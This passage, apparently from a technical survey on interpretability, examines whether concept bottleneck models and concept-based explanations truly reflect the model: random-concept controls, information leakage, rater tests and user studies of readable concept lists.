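### Finding and filling the gaps

To find missing concepts, one has to look at what the current set fails to explain. The methods above suggest the following procedure:

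1. Subtract the average vector, rebuild each vector from its concept scores, and keep the remainder $e_i=x_i-\hat{x}_i$. Set some of the data aside for step 5.
2. Run principal component analysis on the remainders and read the inputs at both ends of the largest components. If one end has complaints about waiting and the other has praise for quick service, the set probably lacks a concept for waiting time. Also read the inputs for which the model and the concept-based classifier disagree, because a small remainder can still change a decision.
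3. Test the ontology's unused entries against the remainders. For an entry with concept vector $\hat{c}$, let $r$ be the part of $\hat{c}$ that the current concepts can't express. Adding the entry reduces the squared error by

$$\sum_i\frac{(e_i\cdot r)^2}{\|r\|^2}$$

4. If a suitable entry reduces the error a lot, the ontology contained the concept and the search missed it, so add texts on that subject to the corpus and search again. If no entry fits, restore vocabularies that an earlier filter removed, or add another ontology.
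5. Measure coverage again on the data set aside, and compare the gain with that from the same number of random concepts. Almost any new concept vector reduces the reconstruction error a little.

In step 3, entries with a very small $r$ need caution. They nearly duplicate what the set already expresses, and the formula scores them on a tiny difference that may be unrelated to their names.

Two older methods automate parts of this search. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) trains extra vectors alongside the named concepts to supply information those concepts don't provide, but these vectors have no clear meaning at first. *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) looks for missing concepts in larger lists. For the yellow-breasted chat, a bird, the first additions included "tree", which may well appear in the photographs, and "melodious song", which can't. The paper suggests that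 the model uses such concepts to compensate for inaccurate vectors for the visual ones, so a concept that closes a gap is not necessarily the one that was missing.

A model can also keep the remainder without naming it, as Steerling-8B does. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that information can then leak through the unnamed remainder, and that correcting a concept may have less effect because the remainder doesn't change with it. Their model learns how the concepts and the remainder vary together, so correcting a concept also adjusts the parts of the remainder that depend on it.

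## Testing whether the concepts describe the model

Simhi and Markovitch imagine naming each dimension of an encoder with a random English word. The renamed encoder agrees perfectly with the original model, but its explanation of a restaurant review might be "ladder", "Tuesday" and "bishop", from which a reader would learn nothing about the review or the model.

Completeness, Cohen's kappa and the fraction of variance unexplained don't depend directly on the names either. In a real concept set the names do affect these metrics, because the encoder computes each concept vector from a name, but a set with quite different names may score just as well.

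### Concepts that span the same space

The Concept Layer shows why. It replaces the model's vector $g(t)$ with $M^{\dagger}M\,g(t)$, where the rows of $M$ are the concept vectors. If these are linearly independent, the pseudo-inverse is $M^{\top}(MM^{\top})^{-1}$. Now mix the $n$ concept vectors into $n$ new ones, using any invertible matrix $A$, so that the new matrix is $AM$. The layer then computes

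$$(AM)^{\dagger}(AM)=M^{\top}A^{\top}\big(AMM^{\top}A^{\top}\big)^{-1}AM=M^{\top}(MM^{\top})^{-1}M=M^{\dagger}M$$

The matrix $A$ cancels, so the layer's output depends only on the span of the concept vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

In the earlier restaurant example, "food" had the vector (1, 0, 0) and "service" had (0.6, 0.8, 0). The layer turned the review's vector (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) into (0.6, 0.64, 0). If the list instead contained "veto" and "salt museums", with the vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), the scores would be 0.64 and 0.096, and the layer would convert them into weights of 1.09 and 0.75. The weighted sum of the vectors would again be (0.6, 0.64, 0). The later layers would receive the same input, so the model would give the same verdict, but a reader would conclude that the review is mostly about vetoes.

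Two sets from an ontology will rarely span exactly the same space, but if both cover the directions in which the texts vary most, the results will be similar. Accuracy therefore tests the set as a whole. It shows whether these 100 directions keep the information required for the task, but not whether the score for "food" has anything to do with food. Agreement with the unaltered model is not evidence for the names either. With the original classifier, the one-layer models of Bidusa and Markovitch matched the unaltered model's answer on 91.5 per cent of Yelp reviews for the task-agnostic set and 94.4 per cent for the task-specific one.

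Larger sets make the problem worse. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a limit on how much a linear classifier loses when it has to work from random concept vectors. If the representation has $d$ dimensions, there are $k$ random vectors, and the original classifier has weights $w$, the expected squared error satisfies

$$E(k)\le\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|^2 & k<d\\[4pt] 0 & k\ge d\end{cases}$$

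where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the representations in the direction where they vary most. The error disappears once there are as many concepts as dimensions. With the 768 concepts of Simhi and Markovitch, a linear classifier could therefore have done as well on 768 random directions.

With 100 concepts and 384 dimensions, as in the Concept Layer, the formula guarantees little, since $1-k/d$ is still 0.74. The actual loss can be much smaller if the vectors for the task vary in only a few directions. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) compared random words with attributes that the language model GPT-3 had written for recognising birds. The random words gave the same accuracy as the attributes when there were 512 of each, but far lower accuracy when there were 64. Accuracy therefore reflects the choice of concepts only when the set is small.

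### Random strings and Roman law

Many concept bottleneck models have an even simpler weakness. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call it the linearity problem. These models compute the concept scores by multiplying the image's vector $f(x)$ by a matrix $W_c$, and then compute the class scores by multiplying the concept scores by a second matrix, $W_f$. The two multiplications collapse into one:

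$$W_f\big(W_c\,f(x)\big)=(W_fW_c)\,f(x)=W f(x)$$

This is an ordinary linear classifier on the original vector. If the rows of $W_c$ span the whole representation space, training can find a $W_f$ that produces any $W$, whatever the concepts are.

Tapli and colleagues tested this on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. One concept set contained random strings such as "yeoxs", and another contained words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio". The linear models exceeded 85 per cent accuracy with either set. A linear classifier without concepts reached 91.3 per cent.

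To fix this, they predict the concept scores with two linear layers and a ReLU between them. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which keeps the matrices from collapsing into one. Accuracy on ImageNet100 was then about 25 points lower with random strings than with concepts that GPT-3 had written for these classes.

This is a clear improvement, but the accuracy with GPT-3's concepts was about 85.5 per cent, so the model with random strings must still have reached about 60 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. Most of the information needed for the task still passed through meaningless concepts. Part of the gap may also be due to the size of the sets, since there were 4,751 concepts from GPT-3 and only 2,500 random strings.

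The ReLU also lowered accuracy, from 87.96 per cent for the linear version to 82.27 per cent in a separate comparison. Training the model to imitate the concept-free classifier raised it to 85.56 per cent. Tapli and colleagues say that models trained this way still need checking for leakage, which seems right, because the classifier they imitate doesn't use concepts at all.

Non-linear steps don't always help. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that random concepts can still preserve the original answers after a reversible function such as tanh, if the classifier that follows is flexible enough to undo it. The non-linear layers in a Concept Layer don't help either, because they come after the projection, and concept sets that span the same space give them the same input.

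### An entropy score for concept sets

Tapli and colleagues also propose a score that compares concept sets before anyone trains a bottleneck on them. They assume that a suitable set produces a few strong matches for each picture, while an unsuitable one produces many weak matches of similar strength. The score uses entropy to measure how evenly a picture's match scores are spread over the concepts.

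A model with an image encoder and a text encoder gives the similarity between picture $i$ and concept $k$. Subtracting the mean similarity and dividing by the standard deviation gives a score $c_{ik}$. The 100 highest scores for the picture are then converted into shares that add up to 1, and the entropy of these shares is

$$p_{ik}=\frac{e^{c_{ik}}}{\sum_j e^{c_{ij}}},\qquad H_i=-\sum_k p_{ik}\ln p_{ik}$$

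The task-agnostic form averages $H_i$ over all pictures. The task-specific form first averages the scores of all pictures in a class, then computes one entropy per class and averages these entropies. A concept that is strong in only a few pictures of a class therefore has little effect on the task-specific form.

The table gives the results with SAIL, one of four pairs of encoders that Tapli and colleagues tried. Lower values are better. GPT-3 supplied the relevant concepts for ImageNet100 and for Places365, a collection of scenes, while those for the bird photographs were human-annotated attributes.

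| Form | Concept set | ImageNet100 | Birds | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-agnostic | Relevant | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 |
| Task-agnostic | Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 |
| Task-agnostic | Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 |
| Task-specific | Relevant | 3.738 | 4.383 | 2.889 |
| Task-specific | Roman law | 4.545 | 4.526 | 4.547 |
| Task-specific | Random strings | 4.579 | 4.565 | 4.578 |

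The entropy is highest, at $\ln 100$ or about 4.605, when all 100 concepts match equally well. Random strings come close to this value everywhere. The other values are easier to interpret as $e^H$, the number of equally strong concepts that would give the same entropy. On Places365 this number is 22 for the relevant set and 90 for Roman law. On birds it is 74 and 89, from entropies of 4.305 and 4.491, so the score barely separates bird attributes from Roman legal terms there. One likely reason is that every bird has a beak, wings and a belly, so most of the attributes match every photograph to some degree.

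The order sometimes reverses with other encoders. Across three datasets and four pairs of encoders, Roman law had a lower task-agnostic entropy than the relevant concepts in four of the 12 combinations. With CLIP on birds, for example, Roman law scored 4.422 and the bird attributes scored 4.456. Tapli and colleagues nevertheless describe the separation as clear across all datasets and models. Some of the published values are also doubtful, since the task-specific results for birds match the task-agnostic ones to three decimals for every pair of encoders except SAIL.

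They also tried using the score to clean up a set in which a quarter of the concepts were random words. They report that random words made up 17.9 per cent of the concepts removed using the score, compared with 13.7 per cent for random removal. But random removal should give about 25 per cent, so either the figures measure something else or the score did worse than chance.

The score can't test the names either, because swapping the names of two concepts after computing the similarities leaves every entropy unchanged. It can also penalise a good set for containing near-duplicates, since two copies of the right concept share the weight that one would have had. It is best used as a quick warning, because a set that scores close to the maximum probably has little to do with the data.

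### Leakage

A concept score can give the correct yes-or-no answer for every input and still carry information about something other than the concept. Suppose that no review in a dataset mentions live music, and that half the reviews are positive and half are negative. A model gives "live music" a score of 0.2 for every positive review and 0.1 for every negative one. Every score correctly rounds to "no", but a classifier that uses the exact scores can separate the positive reviews from the negative ones perfectly.

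This is leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates task leakage, where a concept's score contains extra information about the answer, from inter-concept leakage, where it contains extra information about another concept. The usual measure of task leakage compares the mutual information between the predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ and the answer $y$ with that between the true concept $c_i$ and the answer:

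$$\text{task leakage}_i=\frac{\max\{I(y;\hat{c}_i)-I(y;c_i),\ 0\}}{H(y)}$$

In the music example, the true concept is always "no", so it contains no information about the verdict. The predicted score contains all of it, and the leakage is 1, the maximum. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the matching formula for two concepts $a$ and $b$, whose predicted scores are $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{b}$:

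$$\text{inter-concept leakage}=\frac{\max\{I(\hat{a};\hat{b})-I(a;b),\ 0\}}{\sqrt{H(\hat{a})\,H(\hat{b})}}$$

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) applied the task measure to five kinds of bottleneck model and tested whether each concept score depends on the right part of the picture. Exact scores leaked more than yes-or-no ones, but models restricted to yes-or-no scores were often less accurate. Models that predicted both the concepts and the task accurately could still leak and base their scores on the wrong part of the picture.

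The formula for task leakage depends on good labels for the true concepts. In the bird data of Koh and colleagues, all birds of a species have the same attributes, so $I(y;c_i)$ equals $H(c_i)$. A yes-or-no prediction can't contain more information than its own entropy, so if the model predicts an attribute as often as it occurs in the labels, the measured leakage is zero. This is true even if the model recognises the species from the head and infers the tail colour from the species.

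Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found signs of this. In the original annotations, one person marked the attributes visible in each photograph. These annotations matched the species-level labels for only about 82 per cent of image-attribute pairs. A classifier given only the annotated attributes named the right species 37.5 per cent of the time, while published bottleneck models exceed 70 per cent. The gap is large, although 37.5 per cent is not a strict upper limit because the annotations contain mistakes and leave out shades of colour.

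To find where the extra accuracy came from, the researchers restricted the network to computing each feature from a small patch of the image. The accuracy of a classifier using the concept scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent. Even then, scores for the body, wings and tail often depended on the head. In another type of bottleneck, the concept embedding model, covering the part of the bird that a concept described hardly changed that concept's score.

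Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute leakage to training that rewards each component for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. They added such a penalty. On MPI3D, where the task was to recognise an object's shape, an ordinary bottleneck model was 99.9 per cent accurate, although the listed concepts contain little information about shape. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 24.9 per cent, so most of the original accuracy had come from leakage. On animal photographs with 20 listed attributes, the same change lowered accuracy only from 91.1 to 88.7 per cent.

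Saralajew and colleagues accept that when the concept set is incomplete, a model may need some leakage to stay accurate and respond to corrections. Nobody has labelled which texts are really about ontology concepts such as "pubs" or "veto", so someone has to annotate a sample before either formula can be used.

### Replacing the classifier with a fixed rule

A trained classifier can adapt to whatever the concept scores contain, but a fixed rule written in terms of the concepts' meanings cannot. Schmalwasser and colleagues used this difference as a test, comparing the two on the same concept scores from Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each picture shows an object with a shape, a colour and a texture. The classes are combinations such as "red striped square", so the correct rule is known. Accuracy is in per cent, and guessing among the 36 classes would give about 3%.

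| Labels used to learn the concepts | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the task | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, pictures unlike those in the task | 100 | 21 |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 100 | 78 |
| Labels from CLIP | 99 | 54 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 100 | 4 |

All five models are nearly perfect when judged by the trained classifier. The last one uses VLG-CBM, which Srivastava and colleagues designed to make concept scores more faithful. VLG-CBM relies on an object detector, Grounding DINO, which rarely recognised these abstract shapes. The model's concept scores were still right 85 per cent of the time, probably because most concepts are absent from any one picture, so scores that rarely indicate a concept are usually correct.

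Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose measuring whether mistakes in the labels correlate with the model's activations, since random mistakes tend to cancel out in training. Grounding DINO ranked best of the three labelling models on this measure alone but did worst with the fixed rule, so measuring the correlation doesn't replace testing the scores directly.

The fixed rule works only where the concepts define the classes. That is rare for restaurant reviews but more common in medicine. SNOMED CT's logical definitions, such as the one for endocrine disorders, could supply such rules.

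### Guessing the model's answer from three concepts

Simhi and Markovitch tested the concept names with three graduate students. Each student saw the three highest-scoring concepts for a text, but not the text itself, and chose which of two classes it belonged to. The researchers then measured how often the majority choice matched the answer of a classifier trained on the encoder's original vectors.

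The researchers used four datasets whose classes have meaningful names and picked two classes at random from each. From each dataset they took ten texts the classifier had classified correctly and ten it had misclassified, except in Ohsumed, where they found only seven errors. They narrowed the 768 concepts to the most useful 20 per cent before picking the top three.

Including the classifier's errors is the best feature of this design. If the classifier had been right every time, raters could have matched it by working out the correct class, and the test would have shown only that the concepts describe the text. Because half the classifier's answers are wrong, a rater who always gives the correct class agrees with it only 50 per cent of the time. Raters can do better only if the concepts reflect some of the model's mistakes.

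The table shows the raters' agreement with two classifiers, a random forest and one that assigns a text to the class with the nearest average vector. The last column gives the minimum number of the forest's errors that the raters matched, calculated by supposing that they matched all ten of its correct answers.

| Dataset | Texts | Agreement with forest | Agreement with nearest average | Forest errors matched, at least |
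|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 20 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 7 of 10 |
| BBC News | 20 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| Ohsumed | 17 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1 of 7 |
| Yahoo | 20 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 3 of 10 |

The samples are very small. On Yahoo, the raters matched the forest on 13 of 20 texts, and guessing by coin toss would do at least as well about 13 per cent of the time. On Ohsumed, the chance of matching the raters' result by guessing is about 17 per cent. In total, the raters matched the forest on 57 of 77 texts, which is very unlikely to be luck. The results for the other classifier are harder to interpret, because the researchers seem to have chosen texts that the forest misclassified, and the other classifier may have classified some of them correctly.

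Simhi and Markovitch repeated the test with language models as raters. Each model chose the class whose name had the vector most similar to that of the three concepts. They also used this test to compare their method with three baselines, which name each dimension of the encoder after the word or concept whose vector has the highest value in that dimension. The first baseline chose names from 10,000 frequent words, the second from all concepts at depth three, and the third from the same 768 concepts as their method. The table shows the percentage agreement with the forest, averaged over the four datasets.

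| Rater | Concept similarities | Dimensions named by words | By depth-three concepts | By the same 768 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 74 | 59 | 59 | 61 |
| ST5 | 74 | 53 | 56 | 58 |
| SRoBERTa | 78 | 50 | 57 | 50 |

The last column is the most informative. It uses the same names as the method but attaches them to single dimensions, and agreement falls to between 50 and 61 per cent. The names therefore help only when they belong to suitable directions, which accuracy could not show. SRoBERTa's result is less independent than the others because SRoBERTa is also the model under study. If it represents "saints" wrongly in a text, it may make the same error when used as a rater.

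Texts that the classifier gets wrong are often ambiguous, such as a business story about a football club, so concepts computed with a different encoder might point to the same wrong class. The study doesn't control for this, but it could by showing raters the concepts that SBERT gives for each text and comparing their guesses with the SRoBERTa classifier's predictions. If agreement stayed the same, the concepts would describe the texts but reveal little about this particular model.

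### Discounting "Economy"

Changing a concept score is a stronger test, because the result depends on the individual concept and not just on the space that all the concepts span. Bidusa and Markovitch tried this with the Concept Layer on Yelp reviews. They imagined a user who wants recommendations that ignore prices, so they multiplied the score for "Economy" by a discount factor.

The model changed its classification of some reviews from negative, which was correct, to positive. All three published examples combine a complaint about price with something milder or more favourable. In one, the reviewer liked the waiter and the Caesar salad but objected to paying 7.25 for a margarita.

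We would expect this result if "Economy" represents price, but also if almost any change can alter how the model classifies a mixed review. Bidusa and Markovitch present the experiment as a proof of concept. They don't report how many reviews changed classification, whether complaints about rude staff did so as often, or what happens when the same discount is applied to "veto".

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 negative reviews complain about prices and 100 complain about something else. Discounting "Economy" changes the model's output for 20 of the price complaints and 5 of the others, while discounting the control concept "veto" changes it for 6 and 5. The effect is then specific to both the concept and the type of complaint. If discounting "veto" had changed the output for 18 and 4, the name "Economy" would explain almost nothing about the effect.

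The two changes also have to be of similar size, and equal discount factors don't guarantee this. If $s_i$ is the score, $\delta$ the discount factor and $m_i$ the matching column of the pseudo-inverse, the reconstructed vector changes by

$$\Delta x=-(1-\delta)\,s_i\,m_i$$

The length of $m_i$ varies between concepts and is greatest for near-duplicates. A fair control should therefore move the vector by the same distance.

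If the concept vectors are linearly independent, $m_i$ is orthogonal to all of them except the one for concept $i$, so discounting concept $i$ leaves the other 99 scores unchanged. The Yelp list also contains "Trade" and "Industry", so any of the model's information about prices that is reflected in those two scores remains after "Economy" is discounted.

Another kind of intervention replaces a concept's predicted score with its true value. This should reduce errors if the concepts are faithful, but Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase the error of ordinary bottleneck models. Saralajew and colleagues explain how this can happen. If the score for "curved beak" tracks the species as a whole, the classifier learns to treat it as evidence of the species. When a person looks at the beak and corrects the score, the new score has a different meaning from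 the one the classifier learned.

### A test protocol

These results suggest the following order of tests for a concept set drawn from an ontology:

1. Divide the inputs into three parts: one to guide the search, one to train any classifier, and one for testing. Make sure that the test part includes enough of the model's mistakes.
2. Draw at least ten control sets of the same size at random from the same ontology, and add one from an unrelated subject, such as Roman law. Put all of them through the same training as the selected set. Compare accuracy at several sizes, including small ones, and report the gap between the selected set and the controls instead of accuracy alone.
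3. If the method trains on concept labels, shuffle the labels across the training examples and train again. A model that stays accurate gets its answers from something other than the concepts' meaning.
4. Annotate a few hundred test inputs for the concepts that matter most. Use them to measure leakage and, where the concepts define the classes, to apply a fixed rule.
5. Ask raters to guess the model's answer from the top concepts, with half the cases taken from its mistakes. Repeat this with the names shuffled among the concept vectors, which should bring agreement down to about 50 per cent for two classes, and with concepts from another encoder. To distinguish 65 per cent agreement from guessing reliably takes about 85 cases per dataset, not 20.
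6. Change one concept at a time, and compare the effect with that of an irrelevant concept and a random direction, moving the vector by the same distance each time. Count the answers that change in both directions, separately for inputs that involve the concept and inputs that don't. For a concept with near-duplicates on the list, change the whole group together.

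## Checking that people can read the selected concepts

Wikipedia's editors name categories to organise pages, so a category's name may mean very little to someone reading an explanation. One of the 100 concepts that Bidusa and Markovitch list for AG News is "Sports venue logos", which is probably a category for image files on Wikipedia. The encoder receives only those three words, so a high score most likely means that an article is about stadiums, and the word "logos" would confuse a reader.

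Of the 300 names in the three published lists, 25 have the form "X by Y", such as "Gaelic games by century", "Dairy by country" and "Inscriptions by religion". These categories exist mainly to hold subcategories, and it is hard to say what a high score for "Sports by century" means beyond a high score for "Sports". The list for restaurant reviews includes "Sugar museums", which is clear but odd, and "World", "Places" and "Style", which are too broad to describe a review.

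Bidusa and Markovitch considered a human study outside the scope of their paper. They published the lists of selected concepts for readers to examine, and judged that the Yelp list fit its subject with "minimal noise".

### Explanations that change with the dataset

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports the most thorough test of whether people can use concept-based explanations. It begins with two problems that affect an explanation before anyone reads it.

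An explanation can change with the probe dataset, the collection of labelled images that links a model to concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with both ADE20K and Pascal. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20K, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. With Pascal, "dog" was also important for cornfields, perhaps because dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal's images and only 0.5 per cent of ADE20K's.

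Switching datasets also changed the labels of single neurons. About half of the 123 neurons got a very different label (the main text reports 60, the appendix 69), including one that went from "pool table" to "horse". Only seven of the 69 responded strongly to both of their labels, so neurons with two roles account for few of the changes. TCAV vectors learned for the same concept from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, although each vector detected its concept well.

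The choice of concept names depends on the contextual corpus, even though a concept vector computed from a name doesn't depend on a probe dataset. Researchers should therefore report which corpus they used to guide the search when they present an explanation.

The other problem is that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this with normalised average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with the concept above those without it. Normalising allows rare and common concepts to be compared. The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. For birds, it was 2.3 per cent for the attributes and 65.9 per cent for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, but the concepts that explained it included "toilet" at 39.9, "shower" at 18.8 and "bathtub" at 11.1.

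If a model can hardly detect showers, "shower" probably doesn't explain how it recognises bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. That rule may be too strict, since a model can combine many weak cues into a reliable answer, and a hard-to-detect concept could be one of them. A reader should at least know how well the model detects each concept.

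### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues then recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three groups saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which were present. The software used the marks to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes. A fourth group saw example images for each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Participants | Median seconds per image | Present concepts recognised (%) | Model's answer identified (%) |
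|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 | 71.7 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| Example images | 25 | 11.6 | – | 60.0 |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the participants' marks gave the highest score to the scene the model predicted. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The study used only photographs for which correct marks lead to the model's prediction, so every error came from marking concepts wrongly.

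With longer lists, people took more time and recognised a smaller share of the concepts, but they identified the model's answer about equally often. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* cites this study as evidence that accuracy is highest with eight concepts. The lead is 1.2 points and the standard deviation within each group was 22 to 27 points, so the lead is probably noise. People also did little better with concepts than with example images, which took less time.

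Finally, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing what share of the model's predictions each explained correctly. Eight concepts got 28 per cent of the votes, 16 got 33 per cent, 32 got 21 per cent and 64 got 6 per cent, which leaves about 12 per cent for four. So roughly 73 per cent preferred fewer than 32 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying under 32 concepts. They note that most participants knew little about machine learning, and that developers debugging a model may accept longer lists.

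### Showing only the top few

The concept sets in this field are much longer than that. At the pace of the 32-concept group, marking 100 concepts would take about two and a half minutes per input, and marking 768 would take over 18 minutes. In practice, people see only the highest-ranked concepts. Simhi and Markovitch showed their raters three.

Displaying only the top-ranked concepts saves reading time, but the others still affect the model. In a Concept Layer, all 100 scores pass to the later layers, so the answer may depend on a concept ranked 40th. Ranking by similarity can also mislead, because broad concepts and near-duplicates may rank highest without affecting the answer. *ConSim* (2025) instead ranks concepts by their importance for the answer. Some of its concept sets had 500 entries, and it displayed only concepts with a normalised importance above 0.05. Its test readers were language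 models, which it describes as an approximation to human studies, not a replacement.

Another option is to make the model itself use fewer concepts. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) measures accuracy under different limits on the number of concepts.

| Dataset | 5 concepts | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | 49.3 | 58.3 | 65.7 | 69.9 | 71.3 | 72.3 |
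| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 44.3 | 54.4 | 60.9 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 17.9 | 34.6 | 44.2 | 52.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 |

With 20 concepts, the model kept 91 per cent of its best accuracy on scenes but only 76 per cent on ImageNet. A limit that suits readers can therefore substantially reduce accuracy when a task has many classes.

Longer explanations give people more to read but don't necessarily contain many more correct concepts. In *Clarity* (2026), 13 concepts applied to a photograph of chaparral, a type of shrubland. One model selected 20 concepts, 10 of them correct, and another selected 54, 11 of them correct. In the paper's user study, people judged whether a model was right using only the displayed concepts, which were green if they supported its answer and red if they opposed it.

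People who try to correct a model may also find its concepts less clear than people who only read them do. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants generally reported understanding the model's outputs, but those who intervened gave lower ratings. Intervening may have exposed problems that other participants missed, or people may have intervened because the explanation already made little sense to them.

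### The right level of abstraction

One photograph can correctly be described as showing a fruit, an apple or a Granny Smith, but most people would say "apple". Psychologists call this preferred level of description the basic level, a term that Eleanor Rosch and colleagues introduced in the 1970s. *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (2019) points out that ontologies don't distinguish the basic level from other levels, so a deep hierarchy may offer dozens of correct descriptions without showing which one people would use. The paper predicts basic-level concepts from how often a word appears in books, the form of the word and its position in the hierarchy. It trains and tests the method on 518 hand-labelled concepts.

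Information content is a simpler measure of how specific a concept is. If $p(c)$ is the share of all items that belong to concept $c$ or to anything below it, then

$$IC(c)=-\log_2 p(c)$$

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, and six of them are animals. The broad class "animal" has an information content of $-\log_2 0.6$, or 0.74 bits, while the narrow class "cat" has $-\log_2 0.1$, or 3.32 bits. A class that contains everything, such as "entity", has zero bits. One could keep only the concepts whose information content is between a lower and an upper limit, which would exclude both "entity" and categories with two or three members.

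The result depends on what one counts. By the figures above, "dog" has 3.1 bits in Pascal and 7.6 bits in ADE20K, so the same limits might keep it for one dataset and remove it for the other. For Wikipedia, one could count the articles below each category, but topical links, such as the one from "engineering" to "building", would make some categories look broader than they are.

Information content also doesn't measure whether people use the word. "Gaelic games by century" could have the same value as a familiar concept, so the measure can exclude extremes but can't identify the basic level.

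Uyterlinde and colleagues use the model's vectors to find concepts that are too general. Their encoder places general concepts near the centre of its representation space, so they remove the roughly 20 per cent of concepts closest to the centre. Removing these concepts was important for their own model but helped ordinary bottleneck models only slightly.

### User studies of induced labels

In *Towards Human-Compatible XAI* (2022), Hitzler's group asked people to compare labels from Concept Induction with lists written by people and with partly random lists. The induced labels did better than the partly random ones but worse than the human ones, which participants chose 87 per cent of the time.

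*Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024) repeated the test with lists from GPT-4 in place of the partly random ones. It used 45 pairs of scene types, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, with eight photographs of each type. Each method supplied seven concepts to describe what the first group of photographs had that the second lacked. Participants saw the photographs and two of the lists, and chose the better list. The analysis covers 265 people, who each made 15 choices per comparison.

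| Comparison | Preferred list | Share of choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human or Concept Induction | Human | 83 |
| Human or GPT-4 | Human | 69 |
| GPT-4 or Concept Induction | GPT-4 | 63 |

The bakery example suggests why Concept Induction came last. Concept Induction returned "basket", "bread", "cake", "ceiling", "floor", "person" and "wall". Ceilings and floors are correct answers, because bakery interiors have them and the outside of an apartment building doesn't, but people would be unlikely to mention them. The human list included "bakery" and "store", and GPT-4's began with "bakery shop". The fixed length probably made this worse, because the program had to return seven concepts even if fewer were good.

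GPT-4's lists were less consistent. Participants preferred Concept Induction for 12 of the 45 pairs, and two pairs were tied. For beauty salons, GPT-4's list included "public transport", possibly because the object labels included "swivel chair" alongside words such as "tramcar". Participants preferred Concept Induction's list, which included "hair dryer", "mirror" and "sink", by 66 votes to 22.

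The comparison favours the human lists, because their writers saw the photographs while both programs received only the names of the objects. GPT-4 is also an old model now. More importantly, participants judged how well the lists described photographs, not how well they explained a network.

*Concept Induction Using LLMs*, Barua's doctoral research plan, suggests that these two goals may conflict. People preferred GPT-4's concepts, while Concept Induction produced more distinct labels that were confirmed on neurons. But GPT-4 produced confirmed labels for more neurons, so the evidence for a conflict is weak.

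*ConEx* (2026) measures whether people understand a single concept in the same way, which choosing between lists also doesn't show. Its concepts are groups of example images. The 58 participants decided whether they recognised each concept and described it in one or two words. The study then calculated how similar the descriptions were for the same concept, where they should agree, and for different concepts of the same class, where they should differ.

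This test would also work for concepts from an ontology. One could show people the texts that score highest on a concept, without its name, and ask for a short description. If most people wrote "stadiums" for "Sports venue logos", the name would need to change.

### Broad concepts first

The ontology's hierarchy can make a long list easier to read. Software could show about ten broad concepts and let the reader open any of them to see narrower ones. This is a form of progressive disclosure, which *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) lists among its requirements for explanations that don't overload people.

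The upper levels of a hierarchy need useful names. *Explainable AI Approach using Near Misses Analysis* (2024) groups a model's classes into a hierarchy and names the groups automatically with WordNet. For "chair", it gives "furniture" and then "entity", but only "furniture" is informative. Some automatic names also don't describe what the classes in a group have in common, so users can edit them.

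A model can give a concept a high score without giving its parent one. Uyterlinde and colleagues measured how often the parent of an active concept was also active, for example "building" when "school" was. At their strictest threshold for scene photographs, the parent was active for only 8 per cent of active child concepts in an ordinary bottleneck model and 17 per cent in theirs. A display that let readers open only high-scoring parents would hide most of the active child concepts. The display should instead highlight a branch whenever any concept in it scores high.

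Their model uses hyperbolic space, where room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of concepts grows with depth in a hierarchy. Each concept has a cone, and an image activates the concept when it falls inside that cone. When a user turns off a parent such as "animal", the model also turns off the concepts inside its cone, such as "dog". Corrections fixed wrong answers for 19 per cent more images than in the ordinary model.

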